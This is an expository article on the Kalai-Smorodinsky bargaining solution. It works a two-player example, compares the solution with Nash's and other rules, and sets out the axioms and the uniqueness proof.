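# The Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution and Its Maximin Extension to Many Players

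## Bargaining problems, disagreement points and ideal points

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution settles a bargain by giving each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain over the outcome that follows if talks break down. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed it for two people in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* and proved that it is the only solution that meets four conditions. With three or more people, equal fractions can leave gains unused. The related maximin rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, but several agreements may tie under it, and some of these can still leave gains unused. The leximin rule avoids this by then raising the second smallest fraction as far as possible, then the third, and so on. The formal theory behind these rules began with John Nash in the early 1950s, as Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) recount in *Bargaining and markets*.

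In a bargaining problem, as Roth (1979) describes it in *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining*, two or more participants face a set of possible outcomes. If they all agree on one, it occurs; otherwise, a fixed disagreement outcome does. Each participant can therefore veto any outcome except disagreement. The participants have a reason to agree because some outcomes are better for all of them than disagreement, but they differ over which outcome is best.

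Suppose Alice and George must choose among three joint plans, P, Q and R. They cannot pay each other, but they can mix the plans in any proportions, for instance by following Q most of the time and R the rest. If they fail to agree, Alice gets 30 and George gets 80.

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's payoff | 60 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| George's payoff | 80 | 110 | 150 | 80 |
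| Alice's gain over disagreement | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| George's gain over disagreement | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Alice likes P best and George likes R best, and each of these plans leaves the other person exactly as well off as disagreement would. Q lies between P and R.

### Utility, a scale without a natural zero or unit

The payoffs in the table are sums of money, but the theory uses utilities, which are numbers that represent a person's preferences when outcomes are uncertain. We can build a utility scale for Alice by assigning 0 to an outcome she dislikes and 1 to an outcome she likes. For any outcome in between, we find the gamble between those two that she considers equally good, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the good result in that gamble. If she is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the good result and a 30% chance of the bad one, the outcome's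 utility is 0.7. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists the assumptions about preferences that make this work, including that a person can rank any two prospects, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble equally good.

It follows that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is the expected utility property. The labels 0 and 1 were arbitrary, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius assign different numbers to the same temperature. If u is a utility function for Alice, then so is ku + m, for any positive k and any m. Nash sets each bargainer's utility to zero at the point where they do not cooperate, but the unit remains arbitrary.

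George's gain of 70 cannot be meaningfully compared with Alice's gain of 30, because measuring George's utility in units a hundred times bigger would turn the 70 into 0.7 without changing his preferences. The ratio of two differences in one person's utility stays the same when the scale changes. Theorists therefore usually require a bargaining rule to be scale invariant, meaning that changing the zero and unit of a player's utility must not change the agreement. Osborne's (2018) lecture slides, *ECO2030*, illustrate this by doubling all of one player's payoffs. The graph of possible agreements doubles in width, and the chosen point should move with it.

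In the example, both people value money linearly, so each is indifferent between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average payoff. The sums in the table therefore serve as their utilities.

### The set S, the point d and why lotteries matter

Suppose Alice and George agree to toss a coin and carry out Q on heads and R on tails. Alice's expected gain is half of 20, or 10, and George's is the average of 30 and 70, or 50. The point (10, 50) lies halfway along the straight line from (20, 30) to (0, 70), and lotteries with other odds give the other points on that line. Whenever the players can reach two payoff vectors, they can therefore reach every point on the line between them, so the set of reachable payoffs is convex. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who disagree about going to the park or to the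 movies on Sunday and could toss a coin or let the weather decide. The convexity argument assumes that the players can actually agree to a lottery and that they judge it by its expected utility. Without these assumptions the set may not be convex, and Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex bargaining problems*, survey the solutions for that case.

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d). For n players, S is a set of payoff vectors, each with n entries, one vector for every agreement that the players can reach unanimously; d, the disagreement point, is the vector they get otherwise. Kıbrıs sets out the usual conditions:

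- S is convex, and it is also closed and bounded, so that no agreement gives an infinite payoff and a best payoff for each player exists.
- d belongs to S, because the players are free to agree to disagree.
- At least one vector in S gives every player more than d does.

Kıbrıs adds one further condition, free disposal, which needs a picture and comes below.

With Alice's gain on the horizontal axis, George's gain on the vertical axis and d at the origin, S is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), P = (30, 0), Q = (20, 30) and R = (0, 70). Its outer boundary consists of the edges PQ and QR. George gains 3 units for every unit Alice gives up between P and Q, and 2 units between Q and R.

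Kıbrıs points out that a single player can bring about d by refusing to agree, whereas any other point in S needs everyone's consent. The model describes a negotiation only by S and d, so two negotiations with the same S and d receive the same answer, even if one is about tariffs and the other about who gets the house. Theorists call this welfarism. Critics have objected to it, but every rule in Kıbrıs's survey has this property, including the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

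### The ideal point and relative gains

The ideal point a lists each player's highest payoff among the agreements that leave nobody below their payoff at d. Measured as gains over disagreement, Alice's highest payoff is 30, at P, and George's is 70, at R, so the ideal point is (30, 70). It lies well outside S. If it were feasible, both could have their favourite outcome at once and nobody would need to bargain. Kıbrıs calls the ideal point the "aspiration point", and *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) uses "utopia point".

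The condition "leaving nobody below d" affects the ideal point. If a fourth plan gave George a gain of 85 and Alice a loss of 10, Alice would veto it. No mixture that she would accept gives George more than 70, so his ideal gain would stay at 70. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Kalai and Rosenthal defined a variant that counts every point of S, including those a player would veto. Under their definition, George's ideal gain would rise to 85.

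A player's relative gain is the gain over d divided by the largest gain possible for that player:

(u_i − d_i) / (a_i − d_i)

Here u_i is player i's payoff in the agreement. The denominator is never zero, because some agreement makes everyone better off than d. Under Q, Alice's relative gain is 20/30, or about 0.67, and George's is 30/70, or about 0.43. Under P they are 1 and 0. Relative gains do not depend on the scale of utility. If a player's utility u is replaced by ku + m, the m drops out of both differences and the k cancels. This does not show that a relative gain of 0.5 is worth as much to Alice as to George. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the players' relative gains equal, and comparing them in this way is a further decision about what should count in a bargain.

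### Pareto optimality and free disposal

An agreement is Pareto optimal when no other agreement makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. It is weakly Pareto optimal when no other agreement makes everyone better off. Every Pareto optimal agreement is weakly Pareto optimal, but a weakly Pareto optimal agreement may not be Pareto optimal.

If Alice and George toss a coin between their favourite plans, P and R, their expected gains are (15, 35). This is not even weakly Pareto optimal, because a mixture that includes Q can give them (16, 37), which both would prefer.

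Weak Pareto optimality and Pareto optimality can differ when players are allowed to throw payoff away. Suppose the set is instead the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 4) and (4, 10), with d at the origin. Player 2 can discard the 4 in (10, 4), which makes (10, 0) feasible, and player 1 can do the same at the other end. The set becomes a five-sided figure with a vertical edge from (10, 0) to (10, 4). The point (10, 1) on that edge is weakly Pareto optimal because no point in the set gives player 1 more than 10, so no agreement makes both players better off. It is not Pareto optimal, because (10, 4) gives player 2 three more units and leaves player 1's payoff unchanged.

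The assumption that filled out the triangle is free disposal, also called comprehensiveness. Under it, any payoff vector between d and a feasible vector is also feasible. The added points are never Pareto optimal, since each lies below a point that was already feasible, and they do not change the ideal point. But they can create flat and vertical edges like the one above, and a rule that guarantees only weak Pareto optimality may select a point on such an edge. Alice and George's set already satisfies free disposal, and its outer boundary slopes downwards everywhere, so weak and full Pareto optimality coincide there.

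### Nash's solution

A bargaining rule, or solution, picks an agreement from S for every bargaining problem. Nash's solution chooses, among the agreements that leave nobody below d, the one with the largest product of gains. For two players it maximises

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

Multiplying one player's utility by k multiplies every product by k, so the same agreement has the largest product and the solution is scale invariant. The points with a given product lie on a hyperbola, and the solution is the point where the highest hyperbola that reaches S touches it. Because S is convex, they touch at only one point.

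If Alice gains x, George gains 70 − 2x between Q and R, so the product of their gains is x(70 − 2x). This peaks at x = 17.5, where George gains 35 and the product is 612.5. Between P and Q, George gains 90 − 3x. The product x(90 − 3x) would peak at x = 15, but x ranges from 20 to 30 on that edge, so the best point there is Q, with a product of 600. Nash's solution is therefore (17.5, 35). Alice and George reach it by following Q seven-eighths of the time and R one-eighth of the time, which gives Alice 47.5 in money and George 115. Alice's relative gain is about 0.58 and George's is 0.5, so the Nash solution does not equalise them.

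If Alice and George could pay each other, they could choose plan R, which produces the largest total gain, 70, and divide it however they liked. Nash shows that when bargainers share a currency that both value linearly, his solution gives them equal money profits. George would pay Alice 35 of his 70. He would keep 35, the same as he gets without payments, and Alice's gain would double.

A solution need not involve a lottery. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5.

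Utilities come from choices between gambles, so they also reflect a player's attitude to risk, which affects the bargain. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. Let disagreement be worth 0 to both. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, the product of gains is largest at t = 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of t, it still wants the highest tariff it can get, but it settles for a lower one because the product is now largest at t = 1/3.

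### Prediction or advice

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to interpret a bargaining rule. Nash meant his solution as a prediction of where a negotiation will end if the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. A rule interpreted this way should be judged by how well it describes real negotiations. A rule can also be advice about what settlement an arbitrator should recommend, in which case the test is whether it helps the parties reach a good agreement.

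A condition may need one defence as a prediction and another as advice. As a prediction, Pareto optimality assumes that rational people will keep bargaining while someone can still gain without anyone losing, and Kıbrıs refers readers to Osborne and Rubinstein for a criticism of that claim. As advice it is easier to accept, because an arbitrator who gave Alice and George (15, 35) would have a hard time explaining why they should not have (16, 37). Kalai and Smorodinsky use the language of prediction when they summarise their paper, writing that their axioms "describe the behavior of players". An arbitrator who used their rule would have to defend the same axioms as fair.

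## Equal relative gains: the two-player solution

With two players, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto optimal agreement u at which both relative gains are the same:

(u_1 − d_1) / (a_1 − d_1) = (u_2 − d_2) / (a_2 − d_2)

Let r be the common value. Then u = d + r(a − d), and as r goes from 0 to 1, u moves along the straight segment from the disagreement point d to the ideal point a. The solution is the last point on that segment that belongs to S. Kıbrıs writes the same rule as maximising the smaller of the two relative gains, a formula that matters more when there are more players.

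For Alice and George, d is the origin and the ideal point is (30, 70), so a point on the segment gives Alice 30r and George 70r. Between Q and R, George's gain is 70 minus twice Alice's. The segment therefore leaves S where

70r = 70 − 2 × 30r

This gives r = 70/130, or about 0.54. Alice gains 16.15 and George gains 37.69, for money payoffs of 46.15 and 117.69. They reach these payoffs by following Q about 81% of the time and R the rest. The segment does not cross the frontier's other edge, from P to Q, where George's gain is 90 minus three times Alice's. The same calculation there gives Alice a gain of 16.9, but her gains on that edge range from 20 to 30.

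With two players, the last point on the segment, K, is always Pareto optimal. Suppose instead that some agreement y gave Alice more than K and George the same. Then K is not the ideal point, so George's favourite agreement gives him more than K does. Mixing y with a small enough chance of George's favourite gives both players more than K. By free disposal, they can throw away the surplus until they are back on the segment, at a point beyond K. This contradicts the choice of K as the last point. The same argument works with the players' names exchanged.

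### Other rules on the same numbers

Several other rules look just as natural as this one, and they give Alice and George quite different bargains.

| Rule | What it equalises or maximises | Gains (Alice, George) | Relative gains | Does the agreement change if George's unit changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal relative gains | (16.15, 37.69) | 0.54, 0.54 | No |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | (17.5, 35) | 0.58, 0.50 | No |
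| Egalitarian | Equal gains | (22.5, 22.5) | 0.75, 0.32 | Yes |
| Equal-loss | Equal shortfalls from the ideal point | (10, 50) | 0.33, 0.71 | Yes |
| Random dictator | Equal chances of choosing the plan | (15, 35) | 0.50, 0.50 | No |

The egalitarian rule, which Kıbrıs traces to a 1977 paper by Kalai, puts Alice and George at the point on the edge between P and Q where x = 90 − 3x, so x = 22.5. The equal-loss rule leaves each of them 20 short of their best payoff. They reach this outcome by tossing a coin between Q and R.

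Both of these rules treat a dollar to Alice and a dollar to George as comparable. Suppose we measure George's gains in units of two dollars, so that his ideal gain is 35 instead of 70. Equal gains now occur at 17.5 units each, which is 35 dollars for George, and the equal-loss agreement moves from (10, 50) to (15, 40) in dollars. The Kalai-Smorodinsky calculation becomes 35r = 35 − 30r, and r is still 7/13. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, relates this difference to two views of utility. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fit the view that utility numbers only represent preferences. The egalitarian, utilitarian and equal-loss solutions require the numbers to have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. If Alice and George's payoffs are money, and a dollar matters as much to one as to the other, the egalitarian answer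 is hard to dismiss.

The random dictator, a coin toss between P and R, gives expected gains of (15, 35), the midpoint of the segment from d to the ideal point. Any two players can agree to such a toss, so r is never less than one half. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls this property midpoint domination. Nash's solution has it too, though in this example it gives George exactly the 35 he expects from the toss. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) turns the comparison with the random dictator into an axiom and derives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from it and three other conditions.

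Choosing the feasible point nearest to the ideal point is a different rule from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and belongs to a family that Kıbrıs credits to Yu (1973). With straight-line distance, it gives Alice only 6 and George 58, because George's scale is longer and his shortfalls weigh more. It also fails scale invariance.

### Gains and sacrifices

Equal gains and equal losses can each sound fair when considered alone. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating for a small company with a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients more cheaply, and a deal would save $5 million. Because the money meant far more to the small company, the partner asked for $4 million of it, arguing that this would make the two sides' gains in utility about equal. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner,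 giving up $4 million would be no great sacrifice.

Experiments have not settled which argument people find more persuasive. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs divided tokens worth more to one person than the other and could not pay each other afterwards. Their divisions were closer to equal sacrifices. In a game that Roth and Malouf reported in 1979, eight of the nine results were at or near equal gains.

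Using relative gains removes the conflict between gains and sacrifices, because players with equal relative gains also make equal relative sacrifices. If we scale payoffs so that each player's disagreement payoff is 0 and largest possible payoff is 1, a player with a relative gain of 0.54 has given up 0.46 of the possible gain. Nash's solution can depend on whether we measure gains or sacrifices. In Nalebuff's illustration, Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, while Abe is full after two thirds, and each values every mouthful equally up to that point. Nash's axioms give each of them half the serving when applied to gains, but give Abe a third and Bea two thirds when applied to sacrifices, measured from the ideal point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Abe two fifths and Bea three fifths in both cases, so each gets 60% of their largest possible payoff.

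Nalebuff shows that relative utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of relative gains, is also the same from both perspectives. It would select plan Q for Alice and George, with gains of 20 and 30. Under Nalebuff's weakened version of Nash's axioms, every Pareto optimal rule that is the same from both perspectives falls between relative utilitarianism and equal relative gains. Singling out equal relative gains therefore requires a further condition.

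### Raiffa, Crott and Germeier

Kalai and Smorodinsky were not the first to propose the solution. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, credits it to Howard Raiffa, whose 1953 paper on arbitration schemes presented it as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute. Raiffa also considered scoring each player's worst payoff in a game as 0 and the best as 1, so that an arbiter could compare gains on a common scale. Roth adds that Crott proposed the solution in 1971, based on experiments on how people behaved in bargaining games.

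Roth also mentions a Russian line of work, in which Butrim (1976) studied the solution in *A modified solution of the bargaining problem* and attributed it to the game theorist Germeier. The journal received Butrim's paper in July 1974, ten months before Kalai and Smorodinsky's article appeared. The solution usually carries Kalai and Smorodinsky's names because they contributed the axiomatic proof.

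Some authors still call the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution the Raiffa solution, which causes confusion because Raiffa proposed another rule that goes by the same name. *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* dates the other rule to 1951 and gives the two rules separate sets of axioms. Under the 1951 rule, each player first demands their best payoff among the agreements the other would accept, and the players move to the average of the two demands. They then treat that average as the new disagreement point and repeat the process until no gains remain.

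For Alice and George the demands are P and R, and their average is (15, 35). From there, the most Alice can get while George keeps 35 is 17.5, and the most George can get while Alice keeps 15 is 40. The average of (17.5, 35) and (15, 40) is (16.25, 37.5), which is on the frontier, so the procedure stops.

The result is within 20 cents of the Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs for both players. The two differ because Kalai and Smorodinsky measure the ideal point once, from the original disagreement point, while Raiffa's procedure measures it again after each interim settlement. By the time Alice and George reach (15, 35), Alice can hope for only 2.5 more and George for 5 more, a ratio of 1 to 2, where at the start the ratio was 3 to 7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution therefore depends on whether the parties bargain in one go or in stages. If they first agree to (15, 35) as a fallback and then apply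 the solution to what is left, they also end up at (16.25, 37.5).

### When the fallback improves

Suppose George receives an outside offer that raises his disagreement payoff from 80 to 110, the amount plan Q would pay him. We still measure gains from the old disagreement payoffs, so d becomes (0, 30). George will no longer accept P, alone or mixed with Q, so Alice's largest gain falls from 30 to 20 and the ideal point becomes (20, 70). The segment from (0, 30) to (20, 70) meets the frontier at (10, 50), so Alice gets 40 and George gets 130. The offer raises George's payoff by about 12 and lowers Alice's by about 6, even though George never takes it up.

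Nash's solution also gives (10, 50) here. The agreements that George will still accept form a triangle, and on a triangle of this kind both solutions give the midpoint of the frontier.

A better fallback for George always gives him more and Alice less. It raises his payoff at the start of the segment and either lowers Alice's ideal payoff, at the other end, or leaves it unchanged. The whole segment therefore shifts in George's favour, and so does the point where it meets the downward-sloping frontier.

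### Risk aversion

Fear of a breakdown costs a player under this solution, as it does under Nash's. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, equal relative gains put the tariff at 1/2, as Nash's solution does, when the payoffs are 1 − t and t. With the more risk-averse country, whose payoff is the square root of t, both ideal payoffs are still 1, and the condition becomes

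1 − t = √t

The solution is t ≈ 0.38, which gives each side a payoff of 0.62. The country gets more than the 1/3 it would get under the Nash solution, but its caution still reduces its share.

Each player's scale runs from 0 for breakdown to 1 for the best agreement. A cautious player would accept a modest sure settlement instead of gambling between the best agreement and no agreement, so every intermediate settlement gets a high number on that player's scale. At a tariff of 1/2, the cautious country appears to have 71% of its maximum gain and the Union 50%, so the rule shifts the settlement in the Union's favour until the percentages match. Kıbrıs cites a 1981 theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

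The theorem has limits. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that are gambles and might leave a player worse off than disagreement would. Under Nash's solution, a cautious player may then get better terms, because the other side has to offer more to make the risk worth taking for that player.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, found a weakness in the 1981 theorem even where agreements are certain. Their results show that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on players' attitudes towards gambles that might end in breakdown. Take a country that ranks every gamble among tariffs between 0.1 and 1 exactly as the square-root country does, but is less afraid of ending up with nothing, so that a tariff of 0.1 is worth 0.2 to it instead of 0.32. Its payoff is 2t up to a tariff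 of 0.1, and above that a stretched version of the square-root curve that still ends at 1. Equal relative gains now give it a tariff of about 0.42, up from 0.38. Even if we made this country slightly more cautious than the square-root country about all gambles above 0.1, it would still get a higher tariff. Rausser and Simon prove that such cases exist however small the excluded range of bad outcomes. The 1981 theorem is correct, but it compares players when one is more cautious than the other about every gamble, including those that risk the worst outcome, so it may not apply to someone who merely seems more cautious in general.

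Because risk aversion lowers a player's share, players also have a reason to hide it. If the Union honestly reports its payoff as 1 − t, the square-root country gets 0.38 by telling the truth and 0.5 by claiming that its payoff is t. If the Union falsely claims a square-root payoff, the country gets 0.5 by telling the truth and 0.62 by claiming that its payoff is t. Parties will therefore tend to claim to be risk-neutral when an arbitrator applies the rule to whatever they report.

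Kalai and Rosenthal address this problem in *Arbitration of two-party disputes*. Their arbitrator knows nothing about the two parties, but the parties know everything about each other, so the arbitrator can use each party's report to check the other's. They show that this can make honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by lying as long as the other tells the truth. The scheme does not help when the parties are uncertain about each other.

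### Counting agreements that the other side would veto

Kalai and Rosenthal's variant differs only in its ideal point, which also counts agreements that a player would veto. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* defines the variant's solution as the last feasible point on the segment from d to that ideal point. When d is the origin, Alice and George's best payoffs, 30 and 70, come from plans that neither would veto, so the variant gives the same answer as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

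After George's outside offer, the two versions give different solutions. The variant still counts plan P as Alice's ideal, even though P would pay George 80 and he can now get 110 elsewhere. Its segment runs from (0, 30) to (30, 70) and meets the frontier at (12, 46), which gives Alice 2 more and George 4 less than the standard solution.

The variant is convenient because its ideal point depends only on S, so an arbitrator need not recalculate it when a fallback changes. But it is hard to see why an agreement that one side is certain to reject should affect the terms. Nalebuff argues that a sacrifice measured from such a point looks artificially large to the other party. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* includes a condition to exclude these outcomes, on the grounds that voluntary behaviour could never lead to them.

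Kalai and Rosenthal's variant would also reward a player for making absurd proposals. With the original fallbacks, the plan that Alice would veto gives George a gain of 85 and Alice a loss of 10. Including this plan leaves George's gain at 37.69 under the standard definition. Under Kalai and Rosenthal's, it raises his gain to 41.03 and lowers Alice's from 16.15 to 14.48.

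## The axioms that single out the solution for two players

Alice and George could reasonably adopt any of several rules, and the numbers alone are not enough to choose among them. Kalai and Smorodinsky narrowed the choice to equal relative gains with four conditions, or axioms: Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Nash's 1950 axioms are the same except that they include independence of irrelevant alternatives instead of individual monotonicity, and this difference accounts for the disagreement between the two solutions.

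### What the conditions require

Two of the axioms, Pareto optimality and scale invariance, have already come up. Pareto optimality means that the rule never picks an agreement if another would help one player without hurting the other. Scale invariance is required because the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions satisfy both axioms, but the egalitarian rule fails scale invariance.

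Symmetry applies only when the players are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same disagreement payoff and that whenever (x, y) is feasible, so is (y, x). Both players must then get the same payoff, because nothing in S or d justifies favouring either one. Kıbrıs points out that this suits negotiators with equal bargaining power. Without symmetry, Nash's other axioms allow a family of weighted rules, which maximise the product of the players' gains after raising each gain to a power representing that player's strength. With a weight of two thirds for Alice and one third for George, the rule picks plan Q, where Alice gains 20 and George 30. Equal weights give them 17.5 and 35.

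Individual monotonicity requires that a player not lose when new agreements enlarge the feasible set and the other player's ideal payoff stays the same. Suppose plan R now gives George a gain of 90 instead of 70. Alice's best possible gain is still 30, and for any gain she might receive, George can now get at least as much as before, so it would be odd if he came out worse. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, his gain rises from 37.69 to 45.

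Alice's gain falls from 16.15 to 15, which the axiom permits because George's ideal payoff has changed. A stricter condition, strong monotonicity, requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows. The egalitarian rule satisfies this condition and here gives each player a gain of 22.5 both before and after the change. Kıbrıs presents a 1977 theorem by Kalai that derives the egalitarian rule from strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and a condition that lets us shift the zero of each utility scale but not change its unit. Anyone who thinks Alice has a legitimate complaint about her smaller gain can therefore use the egalitarian rule, but it requires comparing her utility with George's.

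### The proof

The theorem has two halves. We have to check that equal relative gains satisfies the four conditions, and then that no other rule does.

With two players, the last feasible point on the segment from d to the ideal point is always Pareto optimal, as explained with the definition of the solution. In a symmetric problem, d and the ideal point each give both players the same payoff, so every point on the segment does too. Changing a player's scale leaves relative gains unchanged, so the solution is scale invariant.

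To verify monotonicity, suppose that the feasible set grows from S to a larger set S′ while player 1's ideal payoff stays the same. Player 2's ideal payoff cannot fall. Let r be the common relative gain in S and r′ the common relative gain in S′. If r′ is at least r, player 2 gets at least as large a fraction of at least as large a maximum gain, and so does not lose. If r′ is smaller than r, player 1 gets less. Player 2 must then gain, because otherwise the old agreement, which is still feasible in S′, would be better for player 1 and no worse for player 2, and the new agreement would not be Pareto optimal. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

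The second half of the proof, as Kıbrıs presents it, shows that any rule F that satisfies the four conditions must choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement in every bargaining problem (S, d).

1. Rescale each player's utility so that d = (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). By scale invariance, if F chooses the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement in the rescaled problem, it also does so in the original one. Relative gains are now the same as payoffs, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement is a point K = (r, r) with equal coordinates.

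2. Draw a smaller set T, the four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), K and (0, 1). T lies inside S. Some agreement in S gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 at least 0, and by free disposal player 2 can throw away any surplus, so (1, 0) is in S. The same goes for (0, 1). Since S is convex and contains the corners, it contains everything between them.

3. T is symmetric, so F must give both players the same payoff in T. The points of T with equal payoffs run from (0, 0) up to K, and only K is Pareto optimal. So F chooses K in T.

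4. Now enlarge T to S. The ideal point is (1, 1) in both sets, so monotonicity protects both players, and F must give each of them at least r in S. But K is Pareto optimal in S, so no other agreement gives both players at least r. F therefore chooses K in S, which completes the proof.

Alice and George's problem illustrates the last step. Measured in gains, T has corners (0, 0), (30, 0), K = (16.15, 37.69) and (0, 70). S adds only the agreements in the triangle between K, plan Q and plan P, all of which give Alice more than K and George less. These agreements leave each player's best possible gain unchanged, so by monotonicity adding them must not make George worse off. Alice could gain more than at K only if George gained less, so the choice stays at K.

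Individual monotonicity is stronger than the proof requires. T and S have the same ideal point, so it is enough to assume that nobody loses when the set grows and the whole ideal point stays fixed. Roth calls this weaker condition restricted monotonicity and notes that Kalai and Smorodinsky's argument shows it is sufficient. The weaker axiom gives a stronger theorem, and it is easier to accept because it does not apply when R improves and George's hopes rise. For three or more players, however, Roth proves that no rule satisfies even restricted monotonicity together with Pareto optimality and symmetry.

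All four conditions are doing some work, since other rules satisfy any three of them:

- Always choosing the disagreement point is symmetric, scale invariant and monotonic, but wastes everything.
- Giving Alice her favourite agreement, and letting George have the better one if she is indifferent between several, fails only symmetry.
- Equal absolute gains, with any leftover gain going to the player who can still use it, fails only scale invariance.
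- Nash's solution fails only monotonicity.

### Where Nash's solution breaks monotonicity

Nash's solution for the smaller set T is also K, because T is symmetric after rescaling. Adding the triangle of agreements with corners K, Q and P moves Nash's solution to (17.5, 35), and George loses 2.69 because more agreements have become available.

The effect is larger in a simpler pair of problems. In the first, d is (0, 0) and the feasible set has its other corners at (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0). The second is the same except that (1, 0.7) replaces the corner (3/4, 3/4). If player 1 gets 0.5, the most player 2 can get rises from 0.83 to 0.85, and if player 1 gets 0.9, it rises from 0.30 to 0.73. Player 2 can get more in the second problem at every positive payoff of player 1, and the ideal point is (1, 1) in both.

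| Corners of the feasible set, besides (0, 0) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0.7), (1, 0) | (1, 0.70) | (0.77, 0.77) |

When the smaller set is replaced by the larger one, player 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.70 under Nash's solution and rises to 0.77 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nash's solution maximises the product of the players' payoffs, so it moves along the frontier as long as one player's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss. In the larger set, going from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises player 1's payoff by 30% and lowers player 2's by only 9%. In the smaller set, any move past the corner at (3/4, 3/4) lowers player 2's payoff by three units for every unit player 1 gains, so the product falls.

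Whether this counts against Nash's solution depends on what we think the new agreements change. Player 2 can say that every option has improved, so it is absurd for player 2 to get less. Player 1 can answer that player 2 now has to give up less to help player 1, so refusing to concede was reasonable before but looks stubborn now. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom supports player 2's view, and most people probably agree with it. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, quote Thomson's remark that the "man on the street" readily understands and endorses monotonicity axioms.

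### Monotonicity against independence

Independence of irrelevant alternatives also compares a large feasible set with a smaller one. It requires that the choice stay the same when we remove agreements the players did not choose. Nash's uniqueness proof uses this axiom to go from a large symmetric problem to the smaller one being solved, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof starts from a small symmetric problem and enlarges it.

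For Alice and George, the large problem is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (35, 0) and (0, 70). Its sloping side runs along the edge from Q to R and continues past Q. After rescaling, the triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select the midpoint of the sloping side, (17.5, 35). The real feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains this midpoint, so by independence the midpoint is also the choice for the real set. This point is Nash's solution.

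The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to the triangle is also (17.5, 35). It moves to (16.15, 37.69) when we cut the triangle down to the real set, because Alice's best possible gain falls from 35 to 30. The agreements we removed all give Alice more than 20, so each was better for her than the chosen one. Luce and Raiffa objected to Nash's axiom in 1957. As *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* recounts their objection, the axiom covers contractions that seem biased in favour of one player, and these seem to call for an adjustment in that player's favour. Nash himself had expressed some misgivings about the axiom in 1953. The survey prefers the name "contraction independence", which does not prejudge whether the removed agreements are irrelevant.

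Suppose two players are dividing a dollar. With no limit on what either may receive, Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution both divide it equally. Now suppose that player 1 may not receive more than 60 cents. Nash's solution does not change, because an equal split is still available. The ideal point is now 60 cents for player 1 and a dollar for player 2, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution divides the dollar in the ratio 3 to 5. Player 1 gets 37.5 cents and player 2 gets 62.5. The cap hurts player 1 even though it rules out only divisions that neither solution selected without it. Those who find this unfair have a point, since player 2 did nothing to earn the extra 12.5 cents.

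For a single person, independence is close to a requirement of consistency. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, describe a diner who chooses steak over roast beef and then learns that the restaurant also has shrimp. The diner may switch to shrimp or stay with steak, but would hardly switch to roast beef. In their second example, two members of a gourmet club must order the same dish to get their discount. One prefers steak to roast beef and roast beef to shrimp, and the other has the opposite preferences. If only steak and roast beef are on offer, they might well settle on steak. Once shrimp is available, roast beef becomes the obvious compromise, even though the two would never agree on shrimp.

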